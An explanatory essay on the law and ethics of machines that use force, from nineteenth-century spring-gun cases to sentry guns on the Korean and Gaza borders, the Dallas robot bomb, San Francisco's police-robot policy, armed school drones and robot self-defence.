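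On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. The command did not yet exist in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command needs authorisation from Congress and that its planners aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the planners believe Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is doubtful. The reported milestones cover careers, purchasing and the choice of a commander, but not new rules on when a weapon may fire.

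International talks have not produced a binding rule either. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it should be binding. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch wanted the conference to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

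The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objection can block a decision. On 21 November, the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier. Some observers think those states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not block a text but would not have to join the treaty. In the meantime, the general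 law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but it has no specific rule on whether a machine may kill people to protect another machine.

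## Spring guns and sentry guns that guard a place unattended

A gun that guards a place selects people as targets, so it falls outside the American directive's exemptions for defence. Such guns are much older than computers. A spring gun is a loaded firearm with a wire tied to its trigger, and an intruder fires it by walking into the wire or opening a door. Landowners set them against poachers and thieves, and judges had to decide whether an owner may leave a device to shoot people in his absence.

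### A tulip garden, a farmhouse and a garage

In the 1820s a man named Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves stole flowers and roots worth £20, he set up a spring gun without posting a notice, and ran its wires across three or four of the paths, about 15 inches above the ground. When a peafowl strayed into the garden, a young man named Bird went in to fetch it and set off the gun. He was nineteen, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the Court of Common Pleas in London ruled that Holbrook had to compensate Bird.

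Justice Burrough said that Holbrook could not lawfully even have detained Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". On that reasoning, a notice would have made no difference. Chief Justice Best instead relied mainly on the missing notice, which he took as a sign that Holbrook wanted to injure trespassers and not just deter them. On his reasoning, Holbrook might have escaped liability by posting one.

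Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), another landowner had escaped liability because of a notice. A man gathering nuts in the wood knew that it contained spring guns, trod on a wire by accident and lost his claim. *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut decision of 1840, records that the wood held nine or ten of these guns and that the owner could not lawfully have wounded the man himself if he had been there. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) describes the "storm of protest" that followed *Ilott*. In 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, except inside a dwelling house at night.

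American courts mostly agreed with Burrough. *Katko v. Briney*, decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa in 1971, concerned a boarded-up farmhouse that nobody had lived in for years. After a decade of break-ins, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg, including part of the shinbone. A jury awarded him $30,000.

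The court upheld the award because Katko, though he had committed a crime, had not endangered anybody, and the law places human life and limb above a landowner's right to keep people out. The judges also quoted the Restatement of Torts, a leading summary of American law, under which an owner cannot gain a right to injure harmless intruders by warning that a device will do so. One judge dissented, partly because the Brineys said they had meant only to frighten intruders and the jury had never properly considered their intention. The verdict caused a public outcry, and the state legislature narrowly rejected a bill to allow deadly force in defence of property. A later Iowa statute, the Iowa Legislature's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), makes it a crime to set, "in any place", a trap that is meant for a person and can cause serious injury.

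*People v. Ceballos* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of California, was a criminal case, unlike *Katko*, which was a claim for damages. Don Ceballos lived above his garage, sometimes slept in it and kept about $2,500 worth of property there. Somebody stole his tools, and two months later he found pry marks on the garage door. He then mounted a .22 pistol that would fire when the door opened several inches. Two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16 broke the lock while he was out, and the pistol shot the older one in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

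Ceballos argued that he could have shot the boy himself and was therefore entitled to have a device do it. Several courts had accepted a similar rule, under which the owner is not liable if he could lawfully have shot the intruder in person. The Supreme Court of California refused to apply it in criminal cases because an owner's guilt would depend on who happened to open the door, which he could not know when he set the gun.

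The court then found that Ceballos would have lost even under that rule. The burglary threatened nobody, because nobody but the two boys was there. Ceballos had told the jury that he feared coming home to a desperate thief, which is a real danger, but the boy was not threatening him when the gun fired. The court also said that such guns should be discouraged because they endanger children, firefighters and police officers, and are "without mercy or discretion". A spring gun in a Virginia shoe repair shop had already killed a policeman who opened the front door.

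### What the Model Penal Code allows a device to do

Section 3.06(5) of the Model Penal Code deals with devices separately from people, and Hawaii has enacted a version of it. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0703 0306*, a device may protect property only if it meets three conditions. First, it must not be designed to kill or seriously injure, and its user must not know that it creates a substantial risk of doing so. Second, using it must be reasonable in the circumstances as the user believes them to be. Third, it must be a kind people customarily use for this purpose, or the owner must take reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

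The same section lets a person use deadly force against a burglar in some cases, for instance if the burglar has threatened someone with deadly force, but this permission does not cover devices. Someone whose spring gun happened to hit an armed robber would therefore still have no defence under this section, which rules out the argument Ceballos made.

The condition about custom or warning resembles Bohlen and Burns's explanation of why the law tolerates barbed wire. A fence can cut a harmless trespasser whom the owner would not be allowed to scratch. Taken literally, Burrough's principle would ban the fence, and Bohlen and Burns doubt that the principle is part of the common law. They defend barbed wire because its injuries are slight, people can usually see it or expect it, and guarding a long boundary in person is impractical. The first two reasons do not apply to a hidden gun. A warning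 can therefore help to justify a device that causes minor injuries, but it cannot justify one that kills.

### Which objection better sensors would weaken

These cases contain two objections to a gun that guards property. One is that property is not worth a life. The other is that a device cannot tell a burglar from a child or a firefighter.

Bohlen and Burns write that the device cannot distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force the intrusion calls for, or give the warning that a human guard would usually have to give just before acting. A modern device could do each of these to some extent. A camera could pick out a small body or a firefighter's helmet, a loudspeaker could give the warning, and software could choose between a siren and a bullet. In *Landmarks*, Meyerowitz (2019) connects the Iowa case with security robots.

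Even so, a gun with a good camera could shoot more innocent people than burglars. Suppose it mistakes one lawful visitor in 100 for a burglar, and a building has 300 unexpected lawful visits for every break-in (invented figures). It would shoot three lawful visitors for every break-in. Most of the "missile" labels in the Patriot example were wrong for the same reason.

However accurate a sentry gun is, its owner may also lack a legal defence that a human guard would have. If a guard shoots someone he honestly and reasonably takes for a dangerous burglar, the law may excuse the mistake. In *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina court refused to extend this excuse to a spring gun, even if the intruder's behaviour would have misled a reasonable person. The owner must actually have believed that he was in danger, and an absent owner had no belief about the intruder. Bohlen and Burns defend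 the result because a person on the spot might always notice something that reveals the truth. If that is the only reason for the rule, a camera good enough to detect such signs could satisfy it, but not if the law requires a person to have held the belief.

Better sensors do not resolve the objection about property. Even if a camera had correctly identified Katko as a thief, the Brineys would have had no right to shoot him. A device that applied the law perfectly would hardly ever fire in an empty building, because there would be nobody inside to protect.

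An occupied house at night is a harder case. Bohlen and Burns suggest that a householder who sets a gun only when innocent visitors are extremely unlikely is like someone who fires carefully at a murderer and hits a passer-by, though they admit that no court had adopted this view. Better sensors would strengthen the analogy because the device would hit fewer innocent people. But a camera that can identify a burglar can also sound an alarm and wake the household, which makes it harder to argue that an automatic shot was necessary.

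### South Korea's border gun

Sentry guns on a military border are not there to protect property, and in wartime soldiers may shoot enemy combatants who are not threatening anyone at that moment. The two Koreas have had an armistice since 1953, so it is less clear which rules apply on their border when there is no fighting. The objection that a device cannot tell people apart still applies in full.

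The SGR-A1 is a fixed sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the roughly 250-kilometre strip between North and South Korea. The South Korean government began funding it in 2003, and prototypes existed by 2006. South Korea has about half as many military personnel as the North, and its defence ministry wanted robots to take over guard duty from soldiers. The number of guns on the border is secret.

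The gun stands 1.2 metres high, weighs 117 kilograms and costs about $200,000. It works in roughly this order:

1. Cameras, including a thermal one, detect a person up to 4 kilometres away by day and about 2 kilometres by night.
2. A laser rangefinder measures the distance, and the gun tracks the person. The software presumes that anyone who enters the DMZ is an enemy.
3. The gun demands an access code and uses voice recognition to check the answer.
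4. If it does not receive the right code within a short time, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use another weapon, such as a light machine gun.

An operator can override the gun at any point and talk to the person through its microphone and loudspeaker. According to some descriptions, the gun also recognises raised arms as surrender, but the usual account of the sequence does not include this step.

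The detection range is much longer than the distance at which two people can talk. At 2 kilometres, sound takes about 6 seconds to travel each way, and the gun would be unlikely to pick up a shouted answer. The weapons reach up to 3.2 kilometres, so for most of that distance the gun has to wait until the person comes closer before it can issue a challenge that works.

The access code has the same weakness as IFF, because a friend may fail to answer. For example, a South Korean soldier who is out of breath in a high wind may not manage to give the code. The code can also let an infiltrator who has learned it walk past.

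### Whether it could fire without a human

Accounts conflict on whether the gun can fire without a human operator. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University reported that either a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could do so "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Several large news organisations said the same. In 2010, however, Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

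The manufacturer knew the design best, but it also had a reason to deny building a weapon that Human Rights Watch and others opposed. The study and the spokesman may have been describing different versions or settings. A later South Korean gun, DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, can fire automatically, but the company says that every customer has configured it to require a person's confirmation. If the SGR-A1 has a similar setting, it could be capable of firing by itself without being used that way. Public evidence can't settle the matter because the project is secret.

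Human approval is a weaker safeguard when it depends on a setting, because an army can change the setting in an emergency, when its soldiers are overstretched and the temptation to do so is greatest. A gun with no electrical connection between its computer and its trigger would be much harder to convert to firing without approval.

### Sentry Tech, where an operator fires

Sentry Tech, which Israel's military deployed along the Gaza border fence in 2007, can find a target and keep a gun aimed at it, but it cannot shoot without human input. Each station is a small fortified post with a heavy machine gun under a protective cover, and the posts stand a few hundred metres apart. Fibre-optic cables connect them to a control room, where one soldier receives pictures and data from cameras, ground sensors, aircraft and drones.

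According to Israeli sources, the procedure for authorising a lethal shot is "complex" but can take less than two minutes. The guns cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. A person running at 5 metres per second would take about five minutes to cross it, so there is usually time for the procedure. The need for speed is a much weaker argument for removing the operator here than it is with Phalanx. Stronger arguments are a shortage of soldiers, attacks by many people at once, and the risk that an enemy cuts the cables.

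Sentry Tech's operator also has more information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and can look at the person, wait, or open the gun's cover. Israeli sources say that opening the cover is often enough to make people retreat, and that the guns mostly fire warning shots, if they fire at all. Operators have nevertheless reportedly shot dozens of people with the system, and the first known death was in December 2008.

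How much the operator adds depends on his orders. If he is ordered to shoot anybody who enters the strip, he applies the same rule as an automatic gun, only more slowly. He can still notice that the intruder is a child, but he needs permission to act on it.

### When location stands in for threat

The test in self-defence law is whether a person is about to cause serious harm. These guns instead detect that somebody has entered a place, and the people who set them up assume that whoever enters is dangerous.

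| Gun | What set it off, or would | What the trigger left out |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook's garden | Pressure on a wire | Bird was fetching a peafowl |
| The Brineys' farmhouse | An opening bedroom door | Katko threatened nobody |
| Ceballos's garage | An opening garage door | The burglar was 16 and unarmed |
| SGR-A1 | A person in the zone without the code | Whether the person is armed, hurt or giving up |

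Using a person's position as a substitute for their intentions appeals to engineers because a camera can reliably detect position but cannot detect intentions. It can also be reasonable. If an army fences off a strip of land, marks it clearly and keeps people out, almost the only people who enter will have a strong reason to, and many of them may be hostile. The army is then relying largely on the fence and signs, rather than the gun, to separate enemies from other people.

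The rule therefore depends on the fence to keep out people who are not enemies. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 people enter a zone in a year and 45 of them are armed infiltrators. Treating everyone as an enemy is right 90% of the time. If a flood knocks down part of the fence and 200 farmers wander in looking for their animals, the same rule is right for only 45 people out of 250, or 18%. As with Patriot in Iraq, the error rate rises because of who is in the zone, even though the gun has not changed.

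A verbal challenge is meant to correct this by giving harmless people a way to identify themselves. But the SGR-A1 requires a code, which a lost farmer would not know. He could obey an order to stop or turn back, but if he didn't, it might only mean that he had not heard or understood it. The Iowa court's point about warnings also applies here, since telling someone that a gun will shoot him does not by itself create a right to shoot him.

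### A deserter who cannot hear the challenge

Suppose a North Korean soldier deserts at night and steps on a mine in the DMZ. The blast destroys his hearing, breaks one arm and leaves him unable to stand. He crawls south, hoping to surrender. An automatic gun detects him 300 metres away and follows the sequence described above, with a time limit of 10 seconds. (The case and its figures are invented.)

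The thermal camera correctly detects a person, and the rangefinder correctly places him inside the zone. The loudspeaker plays a demand for the code, but he does not hear it and would not know the code if he did. After 10 seconds the system has received no valid answer. If the software can recognise surrender, it probably checks for a standing figure with both arms up, but he is lying down and can raise only one. A crawling man also looks much like an infiltrator trying to stay hidden. If the commander has set the machine gun to fire when no one answers, it kills him without any component malfunctioning.

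The law of war forbids attacking a person who is clearly surrendering or whose wounds have left him defenceless, as long as he does nothing hostile. A human sentry might also have shot this man in the dark, but one who had heard the mine explode could have guessed why he was crawling and did not answer. The gun could use the explosion as evidence that he was wounded only if a designer had thought to program that link.

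Better recognition software would help some deserters, but the designer would have to foresee every form that surrender and injury can take. Changing how the gun responds to silence is simpler. If it sounds an alarm and keeps tracking, soldiers have time to look at the man and decide what to do, because he needs 25 minutes to crawl the 300 metres at 0.2 metres per second.

If the gun held its fire, some infiltrators would probably learn to crawl and pretend to be deaf, and one with a grenade could kill the soldiers who came to help him. A human sentry at close range faces that danger at once, which is why the law gives him some room for error. But nobody is beside the automatic gun, so holding fire at 300 metres risks only the equipment at first. Soldiers behind cover can watch the man through the cameras and keep the gun aimed at him as he approaches. If he reaches for a weapon, they can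 still fire, and by then they have evidence of what he is doing as well as where he is.

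## Police robots and the use of lethal or disabling force

Police officers can send a robot towards an armed person while staying behind cover. American police first killed someone this way in Dallas in 2016, using a robot built to dispose of bombs.

### The Dallas killing

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police at a protest march, killing five officers. After a 45-minute gun battle he took cover in a college building, where police negotiated with him for about two hours. He refused to surrender, threatened to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs.

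CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that Police Chief David Brown told his SWAT team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire. The team improvised a plan in 15 to 20 minutes. They attached a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to a robot's arm, steered the robot to where Johnson was hiding and set off the charge, which killed him. The department later released 12 pages of training material for the robot, and MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found no sign in those pages of an earlier plan to arm it.

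*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) cites a common definition of a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the result. In Dallas, people did all the processing that mattered, and the robot made no decisions about force. People judged that Johnson would shoot again and that talking had failed, and they chose the size of the charge and when to detonate it. Brown, who approved the plan, thought using a police sniper would expose more officers to danger, according to the Dallas Observer.

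In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that the same legal rule applies whether police use a rifle or a bomb-carrying robot. In his view, they may try to kill a person if they reasonably think that he is an immediate threat to other people's lives and that only killing him will stop him. More than a year later, a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

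Whether the killing was necessary is harder to judge. Brown said police "saw no other option", but part of the danger he described would have arisen only if officers had moved in or tried to get a clear shot. They could have avoided that part if they were able to keep Johnson surrounded and wait. But Johnson could still shoot at the officers around him, and nobody could be sure he was lying about the bombs.

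### San Francisco's rule, clause by clause

Dallas police had no written rule to apply. San Francisco had to write one because a 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get local approval for military-style equipment, including remotely piloted vehicles. The city's police had 17 ground robots, five of them broken, and needed the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy for using them.

Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Government Technology reports that the police replaced it with a sentence allowing deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed "any other force option". Peskin accepted the change after the police argued that some situations might require deadly force. On 29 November 2022 the board tightened the wording and passed the policy 8 to 3.

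Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could approve deadly force by robot. All 11 supervisors supported this restriction. A senior officer away from the scene is less likely to act out of fear, but has to rely on other people's reports. The clause did not require the approving officer to see the robot's video or speak to the negotiators.

The rule required an imminent "risk of loss of life" to members of the public or officers. Read literally, the death itself did not have to be imminent. An armed man who has barricaded himself in a room creates an immediate risk even if he is unlikely to shoot anyone in the next hour, so this test is easier to meet than the one in self-defence law.

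The official texts also differ on whether a risk to officers' lives could justify lethal force. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2022), the amendment kept the police draft's reference to officers. But the version quoted in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) omits the words "or officers". Without those words, police could not have used the robot to protect only themselves, so its use in a case like Dallas would have depended on whether the suspect still endangered the public.

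Officers could meet the condition on alternatives either by trying other kinds of force or de-escalation and failing to subdue the threat, or by evaluating those alternatives and concluding that none would work. The second option makes sense when a gunman is killing people and there is no time to try other methods, but it also allowed police to use the robot without trying anything else first.

The San Francisco Police Department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to fit robots with guns. A robot might, however, carry an explosive charge to breach a building or to "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person. The department classed such a charge as intermediate force, or in a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. The category therefore depended on the result, which nobody could know when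 deciding whether to use the charge.

### How the board reversed it

The approval provoked protests. The Public Defender's office had already objected to giving police "the ability to kill community members remotely", and across the bay, Oakland's police dropped a similar proposal after a public backlash (Fortune (2022)).

On 6 December the supervisors voted 6 to 5 to delete their own amendment, which had tightened the police wording. Taken literally, this would have restored the looser version. They unanimously cancelled that vote and then voted 8 to 3 to replace the permission with "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." They gave the policy final approval on 13 December by 10 votes to 1. They also sent a copy of the robot provisions back to a committee, so lethal force could still be allowed later. The ban remained in the department's published policy in May 2026.

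The new sentence is much clearer than the old one but narrower than Peskin's original, because it bans only deadly force. It appears in the part of the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) on ground robots. The policy also lists two "pan disrupters", steel tubes that attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to fire water into a suspicious package. It groups them with explosive breaching tools, which officers may use against fortified buildings and in encounters with barricaded suspects. Firing a disrupter at a person could probably kill them, so the ban should cover it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a small charge meant only to stun someone.

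### Whose danger justifies the force

Officers often justify a shooting by the danger to themselves. They lose much of that justification if they stay behind a wall while a robot confronts the suspect. A suspect who shoots at the robot threatens only property, which does not justify killing him. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, raised the problem after Dallas, asking what the right to use deadly force in defence of oneself or others means "when the police may be far away" (Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police Believed to Be First to Use Robot Lethally*).

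A robot also gives police more alternatives to killing. It can carry a camera or a telephone into a building, and officers who do not fear for their lives can wait. Some people in the San Francisco debate therefore expected robots to reduce the use of deadly force, according to The Robot Report.

The main reply is that moving officers to safety does not help a hostage or a wounded bystander. If a man is about to shoot a hostage, police a mile away can still claim to be defending her. Officers around the building may also be unable to withdraw without letting the gunman reach other people.

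This argument is convincing, but it does not support the method used in Dallas, because an explosion endangers everyone near the suspect. Suppose a hostage has a 30% chance of dying if police keep negotiating, and a 50% chance if they set off a charge that is sure to kill the hostage-taker (invented figures). Using the charge would make her less safe. A bomb is easier to use when the suspect is alone, but then there may be nobody who needs immediate protection. A robot designed to rescue hostages would need a more precise weapon, perhaps a gun, but San Francisco's police said they did not plan to fit guns to their robots.

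Removing the danger to officers could also make force more common. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union agreed with Volokh about the law but worried that police would overuse a weapon that was easy to use and relatively safe for them. With only one killing to study, nobody can yet tell whether this overuse would outweigh the benefit of calmer officers.

### The Policing Project's moratorium

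The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University School of Law, proposes that police stop using robots for force altogether, at least for now. Its moratorium would prohibit police from:

- fitting a robot with a weapon for use against a person
- using a robot or anything it carries in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone
- using a robot to physically threaten a person.

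The second of these would have covered Dallas even if police had argued that a bomb-disposal robot was not a weapon. The moratorium also applies to less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray. Supporters of those weapons say an officer at a safe distance could use an irritant instead of a gun. The Policing Project accepts that this could save lives but thinks the risk is too high while police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability. It also wants more research on how robots equipped to use force affect people and their rights.

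One option it suggests is to keep the moratorium until a task force has studied the subject. The task force would include community advocates, set criteria for safety and accuracy, and propose changes to the law, such as removing immunity when reckless or negligent conduct with an armed robot injures someone.

A separate rule covers contact that is not meant as force. A police robot should not intentionally touch people without their consent or block their way, except to protect them during a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. The rule does not specify whether an attacker counts as a hazard, so it is unclear whether a robot may block a man with a knife from reaching his victim.

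### Axon's drone and the robot makers' pledge

Companies have also tried to set limits. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for a drone that a human operator could use remotely to fire a Taser at a school attacker. Weeks earlier, Axon's AI ethics board, which could advise the company but not veto its plans, had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of Taser drones. Nine board members resigned over the announcement and Axon paused the project, so the public resignations had more influence than the vote.

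In October 2022 six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk. The companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

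A manufacturer that keeps this promise can refuse a sale, or stop repairs and software updates if it learns that a customer has added a weapon. These measures matter most to a buyer who wants a large fleet and years of support. They would not have stopped the Dallas police, who already owned their robot and needed it for only one more task. Most American SWAT teams have access to robots, according to *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023), and bomb squads have explosives.

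A technical safeguard would have trouble recognising that a police robot is carrying a weapon. One of San Francisco's bomb-disposal robots can lift more than 85 pounds, and a load sensor would give the same reading for a pound of C4 as for a pound of medical supplies. The manufacturer could require its approval for every new attachment, but a buyer can tape something to the arm without connecting it to the robot's electronics. A remote off switch would work only if the manufacturer found out about the weapon in time, and police may not want a robot that an outsider can disable during an emergency.

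Companies can also change their minds. In 2026 Adam Bry, chief executive of the major police drone supplier Skydio, was asked about military customers. He said it was "ultimately misguided" for a company in a Silicon Valley office to write policies banning uses that seem bad. The digital rights group EFF took him to mean that Skydio would not restrict how any customer used its drones. EFF argues that companies' ethics now matter more than legislation in determining whether American police arm drones.

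California's AB 481 regulates the police as buyers of equipment. They must get approval before using even existing equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". On its face, this covers turning a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon, whoever made the robot. AB 481 leaves the decision on armed robots to local politicians rather than banning them itself, and San Francisco's supervisors reversed their decision within a week.

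### Drones for confronting school attackers

Four years after Axon paused its project, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, was installing similar drones in schools as part of a system called Campus Guardian Angel. As of July 2026, at least nine schools were due to have the system that year (five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Florida had committed $557,000 to its trial. Deltona High School, which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 drones (Blad, 2026).

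The drones sit in boxes inside the school. Staff can raise the alarm with a panic button or an app, and DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that an AI camera can also trigger the system if it detects a weapon. The alarm goes to a 12-person team in Austin, whose pilots fly the drones using live video and sound. They order the attacker to drop the gun. If that fails, they can use sirens, pepper balls and flash-bangs, or ram the attacker (The Washington Times, 2025). The site of the radio host Joe Pags, citing Newsweek, reports that tactical experts on the team decide whether to use force, while other staff pass information to local police.

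Employees of a private company, who may be more than a thousand miles away, control the drone's use of force. They are in no danger themselves, so only the danger to people in the school can justify hurting someone. That danger is obvious during an attack, but it is harder to identify the attacker through a moving camera when an armed guard or a plain-clothes officer may be in the same corridor. If a camera raised the alarm, the pilots also have to check whether the "weapon" is a toy or an umbrella. Their view of the scene is a safeguard if they have time to use it, but the company says a drone can reach an attacker within 15 seconds.

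The company calls the drones nonlethal, but they weigh 4 to 6 pounds and can fly at up to 70 miles an hour. At that speed, a 5-pound drone has about 1,100 joules of kinetic energy, roughly nine times that of a baseball thrown at 90 miles an hour. A pilot would probably fly more slowly indoors, and the plastic frame would absorb some of the energy as it broke. A head injury still seems possible, and a student could step into the drone's path.

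Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) reports that nobody had yet used the drones during a real attack. EFF points out that demonstrations have used stationary mannequins, and that an attacker might shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it. The firearms trainer Laura Carno objects that the drones cannot get through locked doors, which could matter in an attack like the one in Uvalde (The Washington Times (2025)). The company has fitted the drones with a tool for breaking glass, but this does not help where there is no window.

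There is still a reasonable case for trying armed drones in schools. If a gunman is already shooting children, even a few seconds of distraction could save lives, and pepper spray is far less likely than a bullet to kill the wrong person. But a school can buy the cameras without the weapons. Magill (2025) contacted two districts in the company's home state for *What Do Texas Schools Think About Armed Drones for Security?*, and neither seemed interested in the armed version.

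## Robots that protect themselves or a person from attack

A person decides when a police robot or a school drone uses force. But there may be no one controlling a delivery robot when a vandal kicks it, or a care robot when someone attacks its patient. The robot's software would then have to determine whether an attack is happening and whom or what to protect.

Zhu and colleagues describe each case by its threat, protector and protectee, in that order. A robot that shoves a vandal to save itself is (human, robot, self), one that pulls an attacker off a patient is (human, robot, other), and a frightened pedestrian who hits a robot is (robot, human, self). A single encounter can fit two of these descriptions, because the pedestrian may reasonably believe she is defending herself while the robot's software records an attack on the robot.

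### Property with no right to save itself

Zhu and colleagues claim that a robot is property with no right of self-preservation, and they use this claim mainly to explain what people may do to robots. A person may not answer a punch with a lethal weapon, but a robot has no life to weigh against the person's safety, so even a minor threat from a robot can justify destroying it. They want robotics companies to announce that a person's physical well-being always counts for more than the robot's.

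A robot has no rights of its own, but if it shoves a vandal, the shove could still count as its owner's lawful defence of property, just as a bicycle's owner may use moderate force against a thief. Where the Model Penal Code's stricter conditions for devices apply, a gentle push in a park might be lawful if the robot carried a clear warning, but the same push beside a busy road might not be, because the vandal could fall into the traffic.

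The owner's right also depends on the other person being in the wrong. If a pedestrian reasonably thinks the robot is about to hurt her, hitting it may be lawful, and the owner may then have no right to resist. Zhu and colleagues leave the question of robots as protectors to later work, but they expect the justification to be much narrower than for people who protect themselves.

### How a warning can turn into a fight

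Robots can frighten people even when their designers don't intend it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a robot keeps moving to the middle of a man's field of view so that he can see what it is doing. He is trying to read the numbers on passing buses, and he becomes afraid of the robot because it keeps getting in his way. In another case, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, a posture its programmers meant to be safe. The person feels less safe because they didn't expect it to sit.

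Suppose the robot at the corner also has a module for self-protection (the details and figures are invented). The encounter could go like this:

1. The robot's sensors detect a person approaching quickly, one metre away. The module raises an arm and steps forward as a warning.
2. The person sees a machine lunge at him and pushes it away with a force of 60 newtons.
3. The module labels any push above 50 newtons as an attack and responds with equal force.
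4. The person now has good reason to think that the robot is dangerous, so he pushes harder.

The robot never pushes harder than it has just been pushed, so its response is proportionate in that sense, but the fight can still escalate. Let *p* be the person's push divided by the robot's previous push, and let *r* be the robot's push divided by the person's. Each round multiplies the force by *pr*, so the pushes grow whenever *pr* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1 and the frightened person pushes 1.5 times as hard as the robot did, the robot's pushes are 60, 90, 135, 203 and 304 newtons. The fifth push exceeds the 280 newtons that the factory specification allows for a brief blow to the chest.

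The designer can choose *r* but cannot control *p*, which is likely to be high for someone who is alone at night. If *r* is 0.5, the pushes shrink each round, and if it is zero, the robot never pushes.

If a robot lunges at a person and he pushes it away, its log would show that he touched it first, which is true but misleading. Before labelling the push an attack, a better rule would check whether the robot had moved towards him in the previous few seconds. A vandal could exploit this rule by provoking a warning movement and then hitting the robot, but that would damage only the robot.

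People can signal that they want a fight to end. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then attacked him with a knife. Stepping back restored Rowe's right to defend himself because people widely understand it as a sign of withdrawal.

Robots have no such established signal, and copying human ones may not work. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues describe, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when the person approached slowly. A spoken message such as "I am stopping" does not help if the listener is wearing headphones or speaks another language. Zhu and colleagues think that, until people can read robots' behaviour reliably, the law should require less justification for self-defence against a robot than against a person.

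### The shop robot in Saratov

In a video from Saratov, Russia, a customer's push appears to set off a humanoid robot's fighting moves. The electronics shop Volga Store posted the video on Instagram on 31 August 2026, according to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*, and it spread widely in early September. The customer offers his hand, the robot does not take it, and he pushes its shoulder. The robot then takes up a fighting stance, swings its arms and kicks towards him until staff restrain it. Nobody reported any injuries.

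The shop probably staged the fight. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* points out that an employee seems to touch the robot's back just before it starts to fight, possibly to press a button, and that a woman behind the counter barely reacts. The shop had already used the robot in comic videos. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* quotes a post in which the shop joked that the robot was having its emotions restarted and that the customer might have left with a new iPhone.

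None of this proves that the fight was staged. Mint lists a malfunction, remote control and an attempt to regain balance as other possibilities. A humanoid may well step and swing its arms to stay upright after a push, but that doesn't explain several kicks in the customer's direction well. Even if the customer was not acting, an employee could have started a stored martial-arts routine. The video is therefore not good evidence that the robot had software for detecting an attack and fighting back.

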